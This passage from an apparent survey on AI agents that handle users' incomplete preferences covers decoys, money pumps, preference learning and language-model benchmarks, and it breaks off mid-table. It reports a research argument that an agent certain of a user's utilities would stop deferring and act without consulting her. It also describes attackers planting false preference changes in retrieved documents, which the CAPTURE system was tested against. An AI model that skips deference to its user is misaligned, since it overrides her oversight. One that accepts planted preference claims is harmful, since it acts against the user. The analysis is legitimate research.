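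Tests with real students gave smaller but still useful gains. A public website for student housing showed some visitors six good matches, and others three matches and three suggestions. Among 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial ones, compared with 0.64 for the others. Both groups went through about three rounds of revision.

In a second study, 40 students searched for an apartment with both versions of the program and then went through all 100 apartments to find the one they liked best. The table gives the share who had already found it.

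| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

Viappiani and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 78 percent, from 45 to 80 percent. Some of that rise could come from searching twice, though the second group did not improve on its second search. Comparing only the first searches avoids this problem, but each group had only about 20 people, so the gap between 45 and 72 percent could be due to chance.

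The students also stated more preferences with suggestions, an average of 5.8 compared with 4.8 without them. Among students who missed their favourite on the first search, 83 percent of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second, compared with 45 percent of those who did not. A further test did not establish that the extra preferences accounted for the better choices.

The study's measure of accuracy assumes that each student had one favourite, but Viappiani and colleagues think users construct preferences as they learn what is available. A student who had no settled ranking of two apartments may have chosen one while reading the full list, and might have chosen the other on a different day.

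### Do users want to make the final choice?

Surveys in 2026 suggest that most people want an agent's help but also want to approve what it buys. Ipsos' *AI can shop for you. But will consumers let it?* reports that only 26 percent of 2,000 Canadians surveyed in July 2026 would let AI make the final purchase decision, about the same share as in December 2024. Yet 44 percent had used AI for a shopping task in the previous six months, mostly to find information, compare products or check prices. McKinsey's *AI to browse but not to buy* found in a European survey that 56 percent were comfortable with AI suggesting options while people made the final decisions, and that 47 percent were uncomfortable with it managing recurring purchases automatically.

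Accenture's survey of more than 25,000 people in 16 countries looks more favourable to delegation. *Customers trust AI agents to perform these tasks for them* (Chain Store Age) reports that 74 percent were open to an agent completing tasks such as negotiating deals. But *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports that only one in ten respondents trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The two figures are compatible if most people want the agent to do the work but ask before it pays.

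These are attitudes, and people may delegate more or less than they say they would. Approving a purchase is also different from choosing one. If the agent proposes flight A and asks for a yes or no, the user can turn it down, but she doesn't learn that flight B was equally defensible. She needs to see both flights to use what she knows about next week's meeting.

### What else can settle the choice

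When two options are incomparable, almost anything can decide the choice, including things the user would not count as reasons, such as which option she already has. Truman Bewley added an assumption of inertia to his model of uncertain odds, under which a person leaves the status quo only for something she strictly prefers. A traveller who cannot rank A and B would therefore keep whichever ticket she holds.

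A default can have the same effect on someone who holds no ticket yet. If a booking page has B already selected and she treats it as the status quo, she will book B. Whoever sets the default can then choose for every user whose preferences leave the same options unranked.

Sellers can also add a decoy. Suppose an airline lists A again at a fare $25 higher. This copy, A−, scores 0.85 on cheapness if the scale covers $500. Nobody should book A−, but A may look like the stronger choice because it is plainly better than A− and B is not. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto demonstrated this "attraction effect" in 1982. Shane Frederick and colleagues later found that it may be limited to products described entirely in numbers and does not usually occur when people see a photo or try the product. A table of numbers is a natural way for an agent to present flights, so its users may be susceptible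 to the effect.

An agent that shows only undominated options removes A− before the user sees it. A more careful seller could get a decoy past this filter by offering a flight that scores 0.95 for cheapness and 0.10 for speed. This flight is better than A when the weight on cheapness is above two-thirds, so the agent has to keep it. A then looks like a moderate choice next to it.

The agent also can't tell from the partial order that a decoy has changed the user's choice. Suppose the user chose B from a list of A and B, then chose A once A− was added. These two choices are inconsistent with any complete ranking without ties, but the partial order allows both.

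### Telling a reason from a manipulation

The agent can check whether a user makes the same choice when it reverses the order of the list, clears the default selection or hides the suspected decoy. A user who picked B because of her meeting would still want B, but one who picked A only because it looked good beside A− might not want A. The agent cannot repeat every choice this way, but it can always remove the seller's defaults and shuffle the list.

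*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) argues that the usual principle, that a rational person's preferences should not depend on how the options are described, presupposes complete preferences. Without completeness, some framing effects could be rational. For example, a user may be unable to rank two flights, and the choice between them could be described with "saves you $350" or "gets you home before the children are in bed". Either description may direct her attention to something she cares about, and neither is necessarily a trick.

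It also matters who introduced the influence and what they gain from it. In the supervised housing study, the first group of students chose apartments that cost 587 francs on average without suggestions and 613 francs with them. The higher price would benefit landlords, but of the ten students who changed their choice, eight said the new one was better, and they could compare it with every apartment in the database. The agent can offer a similar check by telling the user what may have swayed her ("this flight was at the top because the airline paid for the position") and asking whether she still wants her choice.

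She may also be able to explain her choice. "I have a meeting at nine" refers to something outside the list, and the agent can check it against her calendar. "It seemed better than the other cheap one" suggests that a decoy influenced her. People can invent reasons afterwards, though, so a good explanation is only modest evidence that nothing else influenced her.

### Trading down in two steps

The user's freedom to choose either way can also leave her worse off after a series of choices. Suppose C has sold out and she holds a ticket for A. The airline offers to exchange it for B, then to exchange B for A−, and she accepts both offers. She had no preference against either exchange, because both A and A− are incomparable with B. But she now holds A at a fare $25 higher, which is worse than her original ticket at every weight.

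Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump, because the seller could repeat it. If B stays the same, the airline can raise the price of A by $25 seven times and collect $175. After an eighth increase, B would be the better flight, and she would refuse to give it up. If the airline also makes B a little worse in each round, the trading can continue longer.

This is the main argument that rational preferences must be complete. A person with a complete ranking would not fall for the trades. With a weight of 0.55, for example, she would prefer A to B and refuse the first exchange.

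In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) distinguishes money pumps that a person's preferences force on her from those they merely permit. The two exchanges above are only permitted, since she could have refused either. Petersen proves that, when outcomes are certain, no forcing money pump works against someone whose strict preferences are never part of a cycle, even if she considers only the offer in front of her. Transitivity rules out such cycles. But an agent that picks arbitrarily among permitted options could still lose money.

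Michael Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) defends people who keep what they have when they can't rank it against the alternative. If the user follows this policy, her choices form a cycle. She keeps B when offered A, keeps A− when offered B, and trades A− for A. No complete and transitive ranking fits all three choices. Yet nobody can exploit her, because she trades only for something strictly better.

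Inertia has two drawbacks. The user's starting point determines what she ends up with, which benefits whoever controls the default. She can also miss improvements that take two steps. Suppose she starts on A, and the airline allows only passengers on B to switch to a slightly improved A. She would be better off going through B to get the improved A, but she refuses the first step because she doesn't strictly prefer B to A.

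A less rigid rule is to refuse anything worse than an option she has already given up. Under this rule, she may exchange A for B. She must then refuse A−, because it is worse than A, which she gave up, but she may accept the improved A.

### A money pump for someone who plans ahead

The simple pump works only if the user doesn't think about the second offer when she accepts the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a pump that works against a person who knows every offer in advance. In a version with flights, the user holds A and will get up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the trading. A−− is A at a fare $50 higher, and B− is a slightly slower B.

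1. Exchange A for A−.
2. Exchange A for A−−.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B−.

She could keep A by refusing all four offers. In Gustafsson's argument, she reasons backwards from the last offer, using a principle of caution. Under this principle, she should accept an offer if refusing it might leave her with something worse than accepting it would, and could not leave her with anything she prefers.

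At the fourth offer, she cannot rank A against B−, so she might take either. At the third, refusing might leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B, so she should accept B. At the second, she is effectively choosing between A−− and B, which she can't rank, so she might accept A−−. At the first, refusing might leave her with A−− and could not lead to anything she prefers to A−. If she is cautious, she will accept A− immediately and pay $25 more for the flight she already had.

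The argument depends on what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what she may rationally choose at any point depends only on what can still happen, not on options she has already passed up. Refusing anything worse than an option she gave up violates this principle, and the argument fails if she follows that rule. She refuses B− at the fourth offer because she has already turned down B, and she refuses A−− at the second because she has turned down A−. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to A or B. She prefers A to A−, and B is not worse than A−, so caution no longer gives her a reason to accept the first offer.

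The traveller's preferences leave her choice at the fourth offer open, so she can use her memory of the first three to settle it without ever acting against a preference. A defender of separability could object that she would face exactly the same flights if she had forgotten those offers, so it seems odd that remembering them should limit what she may choose. Someone with cyclic preferences can also avoid exploitation by planning ahead, but may have to act against a preference to do so. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions on a pizza, and who may have to refuse a topping that she prefers to the one she has.

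Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments differ from theorems because their conclusions depend on substantive assumptions, and thinks one of the crucial ones is probably false. Gustafsson explicitly lists ten assumptions. Because a plausible rule avoids the loss without filling any gap in the user's preferences, the argument does not show that the user must be able to rank A against B.

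Gustafsson has a good answer to the complaint that nobody could rank every pair of options. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one compared them. Similarly, a calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any sum when someone needs it. This answers the practical worry about Alice's 630 pairs of phones, but it doesn't help a user who has compared A and B carefully and still cannot rank them. Even if rationality required her to have a complete ranking, the agent would not know which one.

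### What the rule costs in memory and foresight

The agent has to store the options the user has given up, but the list can be short. If she gave up both A and A−, the agent needs to store only A, because anything worse than A− is also worse than A. To check a new offer, the agent compares it with each stored option at the two ends of the range of weights.

It is harder to decide when the agent should forget the options the user gave up. If she gave up a $200 fare in March and fares have since doubled, an agent that still refused everything worse would book nothing for her summer trip. The agent should apply the rule only within one decision, such as getting her to Thursday's meeting. Even then, her situation may change. Suppose she exchanged A for B, a faster flight, because of the meeting, but the organisers cancelled it and the airline now has only A− left. She no longer needs the faster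 flight, so she may have good reason to take A−, but a strict rule would make her keep B.

If she foresees the cancellation, she can include it in a plan, such as "take B, and switch to the cheapest flight left if the meeting is off". Petersen's rule applies to complete plans, which say what to do in every eventuality. The agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that was dominated earlier by another available plan. A plan that sometimes ends in A− can pass this test, because B would have been worth having if the meeting had gone ahead. If she has not planned for a change, the agent should warn her that she gave up the same flight when it was $25 cheaper, and then let her decide.

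Planning also lets an agent get the gains it would miss through inertia. Petersen proves that a planner who follows the rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain, and extends the result to decisions with uncertain outcomes. For incomplete preferences, reasoning backwards from the last choice guarantees this only if the planner also takes account of plans that were dominated earlier.

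However, the planner has to know what offers may come. A computer can easily check the 1,024 possible sequences of answers to ten successive offers that a user can accept or refuse, but airlines don't announce their future offers. An agent that doesn't know them can still protect the user from the two-step loss by remembering what she gave up, but it may miss the improved A. An agent with a complete ranking would sometimes miss later gains too. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes the related point that when someone loses money because she didn't know which trades were coming, her preferences may not be to blame.

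Some critics worry that remembering past choices would gradually remove the freedom it was supposed to protect. The agent would have more to refuse with each option the user gives up, and might eventually behave as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and derives limits on it. If no unforeseen options appear, none of the gaps in the agent's preferences close. If they do, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete the agent's behaviour can become. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank hay against water. We can predict where the mule will end up once it starts walking towards the hay, but it could have chosen either one.

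A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the rule just moves all the narrowing to the start, when the agent picks its plan. The objection matters more for an agent that acts for someone else. If the flight agent picks a complete plan on Monday, it decides between A and B before the user learns on Wednesday that she has a meeting. To leave her that choice, the plan must include a point where the agent asks her. The agent might hold a refundable ticket for A until Thursday and show her both flights before then.

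## How can an agent learn partial preferences from a person's choices?

Each time the flight agent gives the user a shortlist, it sees which flight she books. After a year, it may have enough bookings to learn from without asking her anything. But a booking shows only what she picked, and the usual way of learning from such data gives every flight a score, which makes any two flights comparable even when she has no way to compare them.

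### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option *a* a positive score *v*ₐ and assumes that

P(she picks *a* over *b*) = *v*ₐ / (*v*ₐ + *v*_b).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if option A's score is 3 and B's is 1, a person should pick A 75 percent of the time. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to whole rankings, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes it as widely adopted. Developers also use Bradley–Terry models to train reward models on people's ratings of language-model answers.

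Suppose the user cannot rank flights A, B and C. When she must choose between two of them, she settles on a weight on cheapness between 0.3 and 0.7, with every value equally likely. The table shows her expected choices if she faces each pair 28 times, and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

| Pair | Expected choices | Share | Share in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 14 of 28 | 50% | 50% |
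| C over A, and C over B | 19 of 28 each | 68% | 74% |
| A over D, and B over D | 19 of 28 each | 68% | 74% |
| C over D | 28 of 28 | 100% | 89% |

The fitted scores are 2.78 for C, 1 for A and B, and 0.36 for D. They rank C first, A and B equal second, and D last, although her only settled preference is for C over D. The model also predicts that she will pick D over C about one time in nine, which she never does. More data would not help, because the model gives every option a score and any two scores can be compared. If her choices went in a circle, so that she picked X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two times out of three, all three would get the same score.

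### What a 50 percent choice rate can mean

The user could pick A over B half the time for several reasons, and each predicts something different about her other choices.

| Why she picks A half the time | Slightly improved A against B | C against D | A against B, sorted by type of trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| She finds them equally good | Nearly always the improved A | Always C | Half A on every type |
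| She cannot rank them and picks arbitrarily | Still about half | Always C | Half A on every type |
| She isn't paying attention | About half | About half | Half A on every type |
| She wants B for work and A for holidays | Still about half | Always C | B for work, A for holidays |

The second column applies the small-improvement test to rates of choice. A person whose weights are drawn evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 would choose the improved A from that test 54 percent of the time. The improvement has to be large enough to notice, because someone who finds the flights equally good but barely registers a $10 discount would also pick the improved A only slightly more than half the time.

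No single column distinguishes all four explanations, so the agent needs at least three kinds of data: choices involving a small improvement, choices where one option is plainly better, and a record of each trip's purpose. It could also let her answer "equal" or "can't say".

### Keeping every utility function that fits

Ha and Haddawy's method, which keeps every set of weights that fits the user's answers, works badly on raw bookings. If she books A over B in March and B over A in June, no set of weights fits both choices. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) similarly say in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* that methods based on minimax regret cannot handle contradictory feedback. They prefer to fit a utility function that may disagree with some of the answers.

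If the user may have real gaps in her preferences, the agent can instead draw a weaker conclusion from each booking. Choosing A from a list of A, B and C shows only that some weight she considers reasonable favours A, so her range extends to at least 4/7. Choosing B another day shows that the range also extends down to 3/7 or lower, so the two bookings no longer conflict. But bookings read this way can only widen the range. The agent needs a stated preference or a long run of consistent choices to narrow it.

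A person reveals more about her preferences when she may keep several options than when she must pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, simulated a person with two utility functions who rejects an option only if another beats it on both. Given options with utilities of (9.47, 3.05) and (7.25, 1.79), she keeps only the first, but given (9.10, 8.88) and (9.47, 3.05), she keeps both because each is better on one function. Their program recovered the shape of both functions from 100 such choices among 60 options.

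It could not recover the scale of either function, because stretching one without changing its order would produce the same choices. The agent could use the result to find undominated options but not to calculate regret or value a gamble. The simulated person also followed the assumed rule exactly, whereas a real shopper might keep two options because she finds them equal.

### Abstaining on close pairs

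Another approach is to learn a ranking as usual and then leave out its least certain comparisons. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Partial Orders*, do this in four steps:

1. Draw several random samples from the data, with repetition, and train a ranking model on each.
2. For every pair of options, count the share of models that rank the first above the second.
3. Keep the comparison if the share reaches a threshold, and abstain if it is too close to one half.
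4. Add any comparisons that transitivity requires.

The third step can produce a cycle. Suppose three models rank three hotels as X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Two of the three models put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X. A threshold of two-thirds accepts all three preferences, and by transitivity each hotel is then better than itself. Cheng and colleagues therefore search for the lowest threshold that leaves no cycle. In this example that threshold is unanimity, so the program abstains on all three pairs.

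The method was tested on 16 standard data sets, including medical records and credit applications, where the task was to rank positive cases above negative ones. Abstaining never made the remaining comparisons less accurate on average. The largest gain was on sonar readings, where the share of correct comparisons rose from 79 to 84 percent, but the program ranked only about 58 percent of the pairs it should have. On eight further data sets with a different ranking task, it abstained on at most about 1 percent of pairs, and accuracy rose slightly. Many of the gains were small compared with the variation between test runs, and none of the data came from a person's choices among products.

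Cycles cannot occur if the probabilities come from one suitable model. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011) shows this for Plackett–Luce and for the Mallows model, which makes rankings less likely the further they are from a central one. Under Plackett–Luce, a probability is above *q* exactly when the ratio of the two scores exceeds *r* = *q*/(1 − *q*), which is at least 1. If *v*ₐ/*v*_b and *v*_b/*v*_c both exceed *r*, then *v*ₐ/*v*_c exceeds *r*², and therefore *r*.

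The result depends heavily on the threshold. With the flight scores above and a threshold of 0.8, the agent keeps only the preference for C over D, which is correct. At 0.7, it also ranks C above A and B, and A and B above D. At 0.9, it ranks no flight above another. The agent can't tell from the forced choices alone which of these results is correct.

Cheng and colleagues also assume that a complete ranking exists, so abstaining means the program hasn't determined it. They note that if the true order has gaps, learning to predict them is a different problem that needs different algorithms. The difference shows up as data accumulate. Suppose the user cannot rank A and B but picks A 60 percent of the time because it usually appears first on the screen. After a thousand choices, nearly every resampled model will put A above B, and the agent will stop abstaining. A threshold of 0.7 on the Bradley–Terry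 probability would still leave the pair unranked, because more choices would not move the 60 percent rate above the threshold.

### Adding "equal" and "cannot compare"

The user can also report the gap herself. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking*, extend models of the Bradley–Terry kind with a third answer, "I can't decide". Each option has a score *s*, and a person comparing *i* with *j*

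- picks *i* if *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + noise > λ,
- picks *j* if *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + noise < −λ,
- and otherwise can't decide.

The program learns the margin λ along with the scores, so the designer doesn't have to guess a threshold. Xu and colleagues report that this method did better than earlier ones on simulated and crowdsourced data.

But the model treats "I can't decide" as "too close to call", which suits the paper's examples of judging which of two faces smiles more or which of two images has better quality, but not a choice between a cheap slow flight (A) and an expensive fast one (B). Suppose the user strictly prefers A at its current price to A at $25 more, and A at $25 more to A at $50 more, but cannot rank any of the three against B. Each strict preference requires a score gap larger than the threshold λ, so the cheapest and most expensive versions of A must be more than 2λ apart. B would have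 to be within λ of both, which is impossible. The same problem affects any partial order that comes from a threshold on one score, including thresholded Plackett–Luce.

An agent with a range of weights can use the answers more directly. "A and C are equal" means her weight is 4/7. "I can't compare A and C" means her range includes weights on both sides of 4/7. If she then says she prefers C to the flight that scores 0.65 for cheapness and 0.45 for speed, her range cannot go above 0.75. The agent then knows that the upper end of her range lies between 0.57 and 0.75. It could not have learned this from "equal" or from a forced choice.

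"Can't compare" may also mean she knows too little about the options. Xu and colleagues describe a voting website, Allourideas, that lets people who can't decide give a reason, such as liking both ideas, thinking them the same, or not knowing enough about either. A shopping agent could offer the same reasons, since only the last reason calls for more facts.

### Fitting one function so that the agent can bargain

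A bargaining agent has a practical reason to want a single number for every deal, since many bidding strategies work by lowering a target utility from round to round. Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, fit such numbers to a ranking of only some of the possible deals. They assume an additive utility function, with one number for each value of each issue. If the user ranks deal *o* above deal *o*′, the numbers should satisfy

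*u*(*o*) − *u*(*o*′) + *z* ≥ 0, with *z* ≥ 0,

where *z* is the amount by which the function gets that comparison wrong. A linear programme, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds the numbers that make the total of all the *z*'s as small as possible. Setting every number to zero would satisfy all the constraints, so the agent must also know the user's best deal, whose utility it fixes at 1. If the total stays above zero, no additive function fits her answers, which may mean that she made a mistake.

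In a test on simulated households trading electricity, each deal set the type of energy and the amount to buy or sell in each period. There were 147 possible deals with two periods and 7,203 with four. In the four-period problem, ranking about 50 deals was enough to estimate the order of all 7,203 almost perfectly. The function has only about 30 unknown numbers, which helps explain why such a short ranking was enough.

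The negotiation test measured how much the agent's offers differed in utility from those it would have made with full knowledge of the person's preferences. When the agent had a ranking of 50 deals, the differences added up to 0.12 over 180 rounds. With a simpler method that gave points to whatever appeared in highly ranked deals, the total was 2.56. The opponent never accepted an offer, so the test did not measure the quality of final agreements.

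Every simulated household had a complete additive ranking, so the tests show that the method can fill in preferences an agent hasn't learned, but not how it handles a user whose preferences are incomplete. Many utility functions may fit the user's answers equally well, and the programme returns one of them without indicating which comparisons her answers don't settle. An agent can use the same inequalities to identify these comparisons. For any two deals, it can calculate the largest and smallest difference in utility among all the functions that fit. If one is positive and the other negative, her answers don't determine which deal she prefers, and the agent should check with her before trading one for the other.

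### Is alignment data flawed because annotators must choose?

Developers who train language models on human feedback often show an annotator two answers and ask which is better. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this procedure is "flawed from the start" because annotators cannot say that two answers are incomparable.

In a model known as the assistance game, an agent can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person, who then either allows the plan or switches the agent off. The agent's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices.

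1. If she never makes mistakes, deferring is never worse than acting alone.
2. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the agent is certain of her utilities, it does better by not deferring. Suppose it is sure that a new flight is worth 0.60 to her and her present one 0.50, and that she picks the wrong one a seventh of the time. Deferring is worth about 0.586, so it books the new flight without consulting her.
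3. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may weigh her objectives slightly differently each time, and so reverse her choices.
4. The agent takes these reversals for mistakes. If it is also certain of her utilities, it stops deferring to someone who has made no mistake at all.

The third step has a useful consequence. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are her two utility functions, her choices between *x* and *y* vary in proportion to

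|[*u*₁(*x*) − *u*₁(*y*)] − [*u*₂(*x*) − *u*₂(*y*)]|.

If the two functions are the cheapness and speed scores, this term is 1.4 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and zero for C and D. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no such term, so it wrongly predicted that the user would sometimes pick D over C. At least part of the criticism therefore holds, because forced choices between options with large trade-offs are noisier than the standard model allows, and the extra noise isn't due to carelessness.

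The conclusion about deferring holds only for an agent with no uncertainty about the person's utilities. Such an agent is plausible, since a standard reward model returns a single score, but an agent that tracks its uncertainty may still defer after learning from forced choices. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which agents learned from 30 noisy choices. The agent that used a single best estimate never deferred, while the agents that used probabilities sometimes did. This supports their case for modelling uncertainty, but it doesn't test the effect of incomparability, because each simulated person had only one utility function.

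Their remedy also doesn't guarantee that the agent will defer to the person. If she can report incomparability and otherwise makes no mistakes, deferring is never dominated. Deferring is therefore permissible, but acting without her may be permissible too. If she does make mistakes and the agent is certain, deferring is always dominated, even if she can report incomparability.

The proofs don't settle how much harm forced choices do in practice. Nielsen and Rigotti found that forced choice captured people's tastes fairly well for simple gambles. Two long answers to a difficult question differ in many more ways, so annotators may have more trouble ranking them. Letting annotators answer "equal" or "can't say" would take little extra effort and would show how often they have this trouble.

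### When several rankings look like one confused one

The fourth explanation for a 50 percent choice rate was that two contexts had been mixed. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied such mixtures in language models. They had seven open-weight models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, make repeated forced choices between pairs of items from lists of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life.

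If one score plus independent noise explained the choices, they would satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. When *a* beats *b* at least half the time and *b* beats *c* at least half the time, *a* must beat *c* at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two. The models violated this condition by more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when Chawla and colleagues held the wording and order of the options fixed.

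They then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On each choice, the mixture picks ranking *k* with probability π_k and chooses according to that ranking's scores, apart from some chance α_k of choosing at random:

P(*a* over *b*) = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · *v*ₐₖ/(*v*ₐₖ + *v*_bₖ)].

This approach matched or beat a single ranking in most cases when tested on pairs not used for fitting. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

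The half-lives have correct answers, so several rankings can reflect confusion as well as competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could look like a mixture of rankings, and that they have no independent confirmation of the rankings they found. Their method worked well on artificial data with up to four rankings but less well with five, and some of the models appeared to have nearly five.

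The mathematics applies to people too. Suppose the flight user's weight is 0.35 on work trips and 0.65 on holidays, and she takes equally many of each. She ranks the flights B, C, D, A for work and A, C, D, B for holidays. In the pooled record, she picks D over A half the time and A over C half the time. If a single score explained her choices, she would therefore pick D over C at least half the time, but she always picks C over D. Both rankings are coherent, and the contradiction comes only from pooling them.

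With three contexts, the pooled choices can form a cycle. Suppose she ranks three hotels X, Y, Z for work, Y, Z, X for holidays and Z, X, Y for family visits. She then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X in two contexts out of three, the same pattern as the three disagreeing models earlier. Contexts that differ only in how she weighs price against speed cannot produce a cycle, because the majority always agrees with the ranking at the middle weight. If careful, repeated choices form a cycle, the agent should look for a feature it isn't recording.

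It is less clear whether individual people have several rankings, as these language models seem to. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the car dilemmas and found three rankings, with shares of 59, 26 and 15 percent. The most common mostly favoured children and pregnant women, and the second favoured doctors and executives. But the answers came from many people, so each ranking could belong to a different group of them. Researchers can ask a language model about all 1,225 pairs many times, but a traveller would not answer that many questions.

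Finding a mixture doesn't prove that contexts caused it, either. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) points out that a partial order can be treated as a mixture, with one component for each complete ranking that respects it. A user who has a real gap in their preferences and picks arbitrarily could therefore produce the same data as one with several contexts. The agent should check whether the rankings match anything it can observe, such as the purpose of the trip. It can record a condition if they do, and should otherwise leave the flights unranked.

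### When a stored preference no longer fits

Preferences also change over time, so an agent that remembers its user for months has to decide what to do when new evidence contradicts its record. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an agent that has stored a preference for detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, it reads that the user now wants short summaries without code. She may have moved into management, may want brevity only in short daily meetings, or may have been sarcastic. Or an attacker may have planted the sentence in a document the agent retrieved.

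Simple rules for deciding whether to accept a claim that a user's preference has changed use only the time since the old preference was last confirmed and the source of the new claim. Hossain and colleagues prove that, against the worst attacker, any such rule's rate of accepting false claims plus its rate of rejecting genuine ones is at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how different the two kinds of claim can be made to look. If an attacker can imitate a genuine change perfectly, δ is zero and the two error rates add up to at least 100 percent. Asking the user avoids this limit because the answer provides new information.

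The CAPTURE system can keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular context, replace it, quarantine a claim, or ask the user. It asks when it is too unsure which of the other options is right, up to about once in twelve interactions. Quarantined claims cannot affect its answers, and they expire after about two weeks unless something confirms them. CAPTURE also lets preferences fade at different speeds. After nine days without confirmation, and before any learned adjustment, a lasting preference keeps 91 percent of its strength, one tied to a project keeps 41 percent, and a passing goal keeps 1 percent.

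The main test used 480 synthetic conversations:

| Method | Planted claims that affected an answer | Genuine changes followed | Remarks wrongly stored as changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the latest statement | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

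Much of the improvement came from the training labels, since the simpler model achieved most of it. An attacker who adapted to CAPTURE raised the success rate of planted claims to 24.7 percent, about the same as the 22.1 percent for a system that trusts only the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues also replayed conversations collected from 40 real people over two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its lead over a system that simply replaces contradicted records, but the researchers had added the attacks themselves, and the answers to CAPTURE's questions were always correct.

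For a user whose preferences depend on context, the option to narrow a preference matters most. When context explained the contradiction, CAPTURE narrowed the preference 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the system that replaces records. A flight agent with the same option could store "prefers speed for work trips" without erasing the user's preferences for holidays.

None of the six actions records that the user has no settled preference, so an agent could mistake a real gap for a series of changes of mind. An agent that stores an exact weight of 0.45 will see a contradiction whenever she books A over B, and may revise her record, quarantine the booking or interrupt her with a question. For an agent that stores the range from 0.3 to 0.7, booking either flight is consistent with the range. It needs to ask only when no weight in the range allows her choice, such as when she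 passes over C for the flight that scores 0.65 and 0.45. To interpret that choice later, it should store the date, the purpose of the trip and the list she chose from along with the range.

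## How well do language-model agents handle incomplete preferences?

An agent that runs on a language model may have only a page of notes on what its user has told it, rather than a stored range of weights. From those notes, it has to work out what she prefers, what she has left open, and whether the gaps matter for the booking. Researchers tested these skills in several ways in 2026, and the models made different mistakes in different tests.

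### When the stated preferences give no answer

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of people's preferences and asked questions about them, some of which couldn't be answered from the lists. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 30 questions of each type, most about rankings of 50 to 200 items. When the preferences didn't settle a question, a model scored a point only if it recognised this.

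The models did worst when they compared bundles. Suppose a user ranks four books A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and the agent can buy two. She would prefer A and C to B and D, because she ranks A above B and C above D. But her ranking doesn't determine whether she would prefer A and D to B and C. She might want her favourite above all, or she might prefer two good books to one excellent book and one poor one.

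Given a complete ranking of 50 items, all four models correctly answered every comparison of this kind that the ranking settled. When the ranking didn't settle the comparison, GPT-5.2 declined to choose 17 percent of the time and the other three never did. They nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle contained about 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption, and giving them credit for doing so would raise a model's score by at most 17 percentage points. An agent that does this would buy A and D without telling the user that she might have preferred B and C.

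The wording of the task doesn't explain the failure. For rankings with ties or missing items, the questions ended with "if known", but no model declined to choose in more than 20 percent of cases. When Hosseini and colleagues described a person who likes pizza most, then sushi, and so on, GPT-5.2 chose a meal in all 60 unsettled comparisons. Letting the models write code didn't help, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

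Some models did better when the gap was easy to see. GPT-5.2 always detected the gap when the question was about the rank of a missing item or the item at a position beyond the end of the list. It was less reliable when it had to compare two missing items, and on the shortest lists it detected the gap only 43 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed most such gaps in lists of 200 items, sometimes because it filled in the rest of the list itself.

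### Opposite errors on partial orders

The models also received partial orders, given as sets of pairwise preferences among 100 items. To tell whether someone prefers X to Y, a model has to look for a chain of stated preferences that connects them. If no chain runs in either direction, the two are incomparable. The table gives the share of correct answers with 150 stated preferences and a chain of length nine between the items in each comparable pair. Each model answered once in its own words and once from a list of options that included "not enough information".

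| Model | Settled pairs, own words | Settled pairs, with the option | Unsettled pairs, own words | Unsettled pairs, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
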